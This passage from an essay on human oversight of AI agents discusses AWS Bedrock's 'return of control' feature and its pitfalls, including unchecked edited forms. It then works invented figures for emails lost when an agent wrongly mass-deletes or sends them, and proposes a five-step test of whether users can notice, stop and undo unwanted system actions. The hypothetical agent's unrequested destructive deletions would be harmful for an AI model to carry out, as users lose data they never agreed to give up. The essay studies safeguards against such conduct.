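Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a feature called return of control that lets users correct an agent's proposed action. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* describes an employee who asks an HR assistant for three days off. With ordinary confirmation, the employee can only confirm or reject the request. With return of control, the agent passes the request to the application, which displays it as a form. The employee sees that the leave starts on a Sunday, corrects the date and submits the form. The application then files the request itself, so the agent can't misread the correction.

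If someone edits a form after the agent has checked the request, the application has to check the final version. In AWS's example, the agent confirms that the employee has enough leave before it hands over the form, but the employee can then change three days to 100.

The name is also a little misleading, because control returns to the developer's application and not necessarily to a person. The application may show the action to a user, but AWS's documentation explains that it may also check, change or reject the action by itself. A product can therefore use the feature without giving its users any control. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents simplifies agent creation and launches Return of Control capability* (2024) promotes it as a way to run slow jobs, such as encoding videos, in the background.

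### Which change saves most

A simple calculation helps to compare these devices. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes 60 emails a minute until someone stops it:

loss = emails deleted per minute × minutes to notice, understand and stop × share that nobody can recover

The person takes nine minutes to notice, four to understand and two to stop the agent, and half of the deleted emails are unrecoverable. The loss is 60 × 15 × 0.5 = 450 emails. The table shows what happens if the designer makes one change and leaves everything else alone:

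| Design | Minutes to notice, understand and stop | Emails deleted | Share unrecoverable | Emails lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9 + 4 + 2 | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| Alert about mass deletion | 1 + 4 + 2 | 420 | 50% | 210 |
| Clearer summary | 9 + 1 + 2 | 720 | 50% | 360 |
| Instant, harmless pause | 9 + 0 + 0 | 540 | 50% | 270 |
| Trash folder | 9 + 4 + 2 | 900 | 10% | 90 |

The trash folder saves the most emails, at 360, followed by the alert at 240, the pause at 180 and the summary at 90. The pause prevents deletions during the two minutes it would otherwise take to stop the agent, and during the four minutes the person still needs to work out what happened.

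Which safeguard reduces the loss most depends on the situation. If the agent is sending unwanted emails instead of deleting them, a trash folder can't recover any. The starting loss is 900 emails, and the alert reduces it the most, by 480. If the person is already watching, as Yue was, noticing takes no time and the starting loss is 180 emails. The pause prevents all of that loss, and the trash folder reduces it by 144.

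The savings also overlap, so once the trash folder is in place, adding the alert saves only another 48 emails. The alert may still be worth having, because the formula leaves out the work of restoring recoverable emails. The person has to find and restore 810 emails with the trash folder alone, but 378 with both.

### A test for any default

A designer can measure these times instead of inventing them. The test needs a few people who use the product but didn't build it, and some ordinary work for them to do. While they are busy, the system does something harmless that they wouldn't want. The designer then records whether each person can do the following, and how long it takes:

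1. Notice what happened without a hint.
2. Explain what the system did and which setting allowed it.
3. Stop it from the device they are using, with nothing still running elsewhere.
4. Put everything back as it was.
5. Change the setting so that it won't happen again.

The designer should check that the new setting is still in place the next day, in a new session and after a change of mode. The slowest times matter more than the average because the people who take longest lose the most. A default isn't reclaimable if people who want to leave it get stuck at any of the five steps, however quickly they manage the other four.
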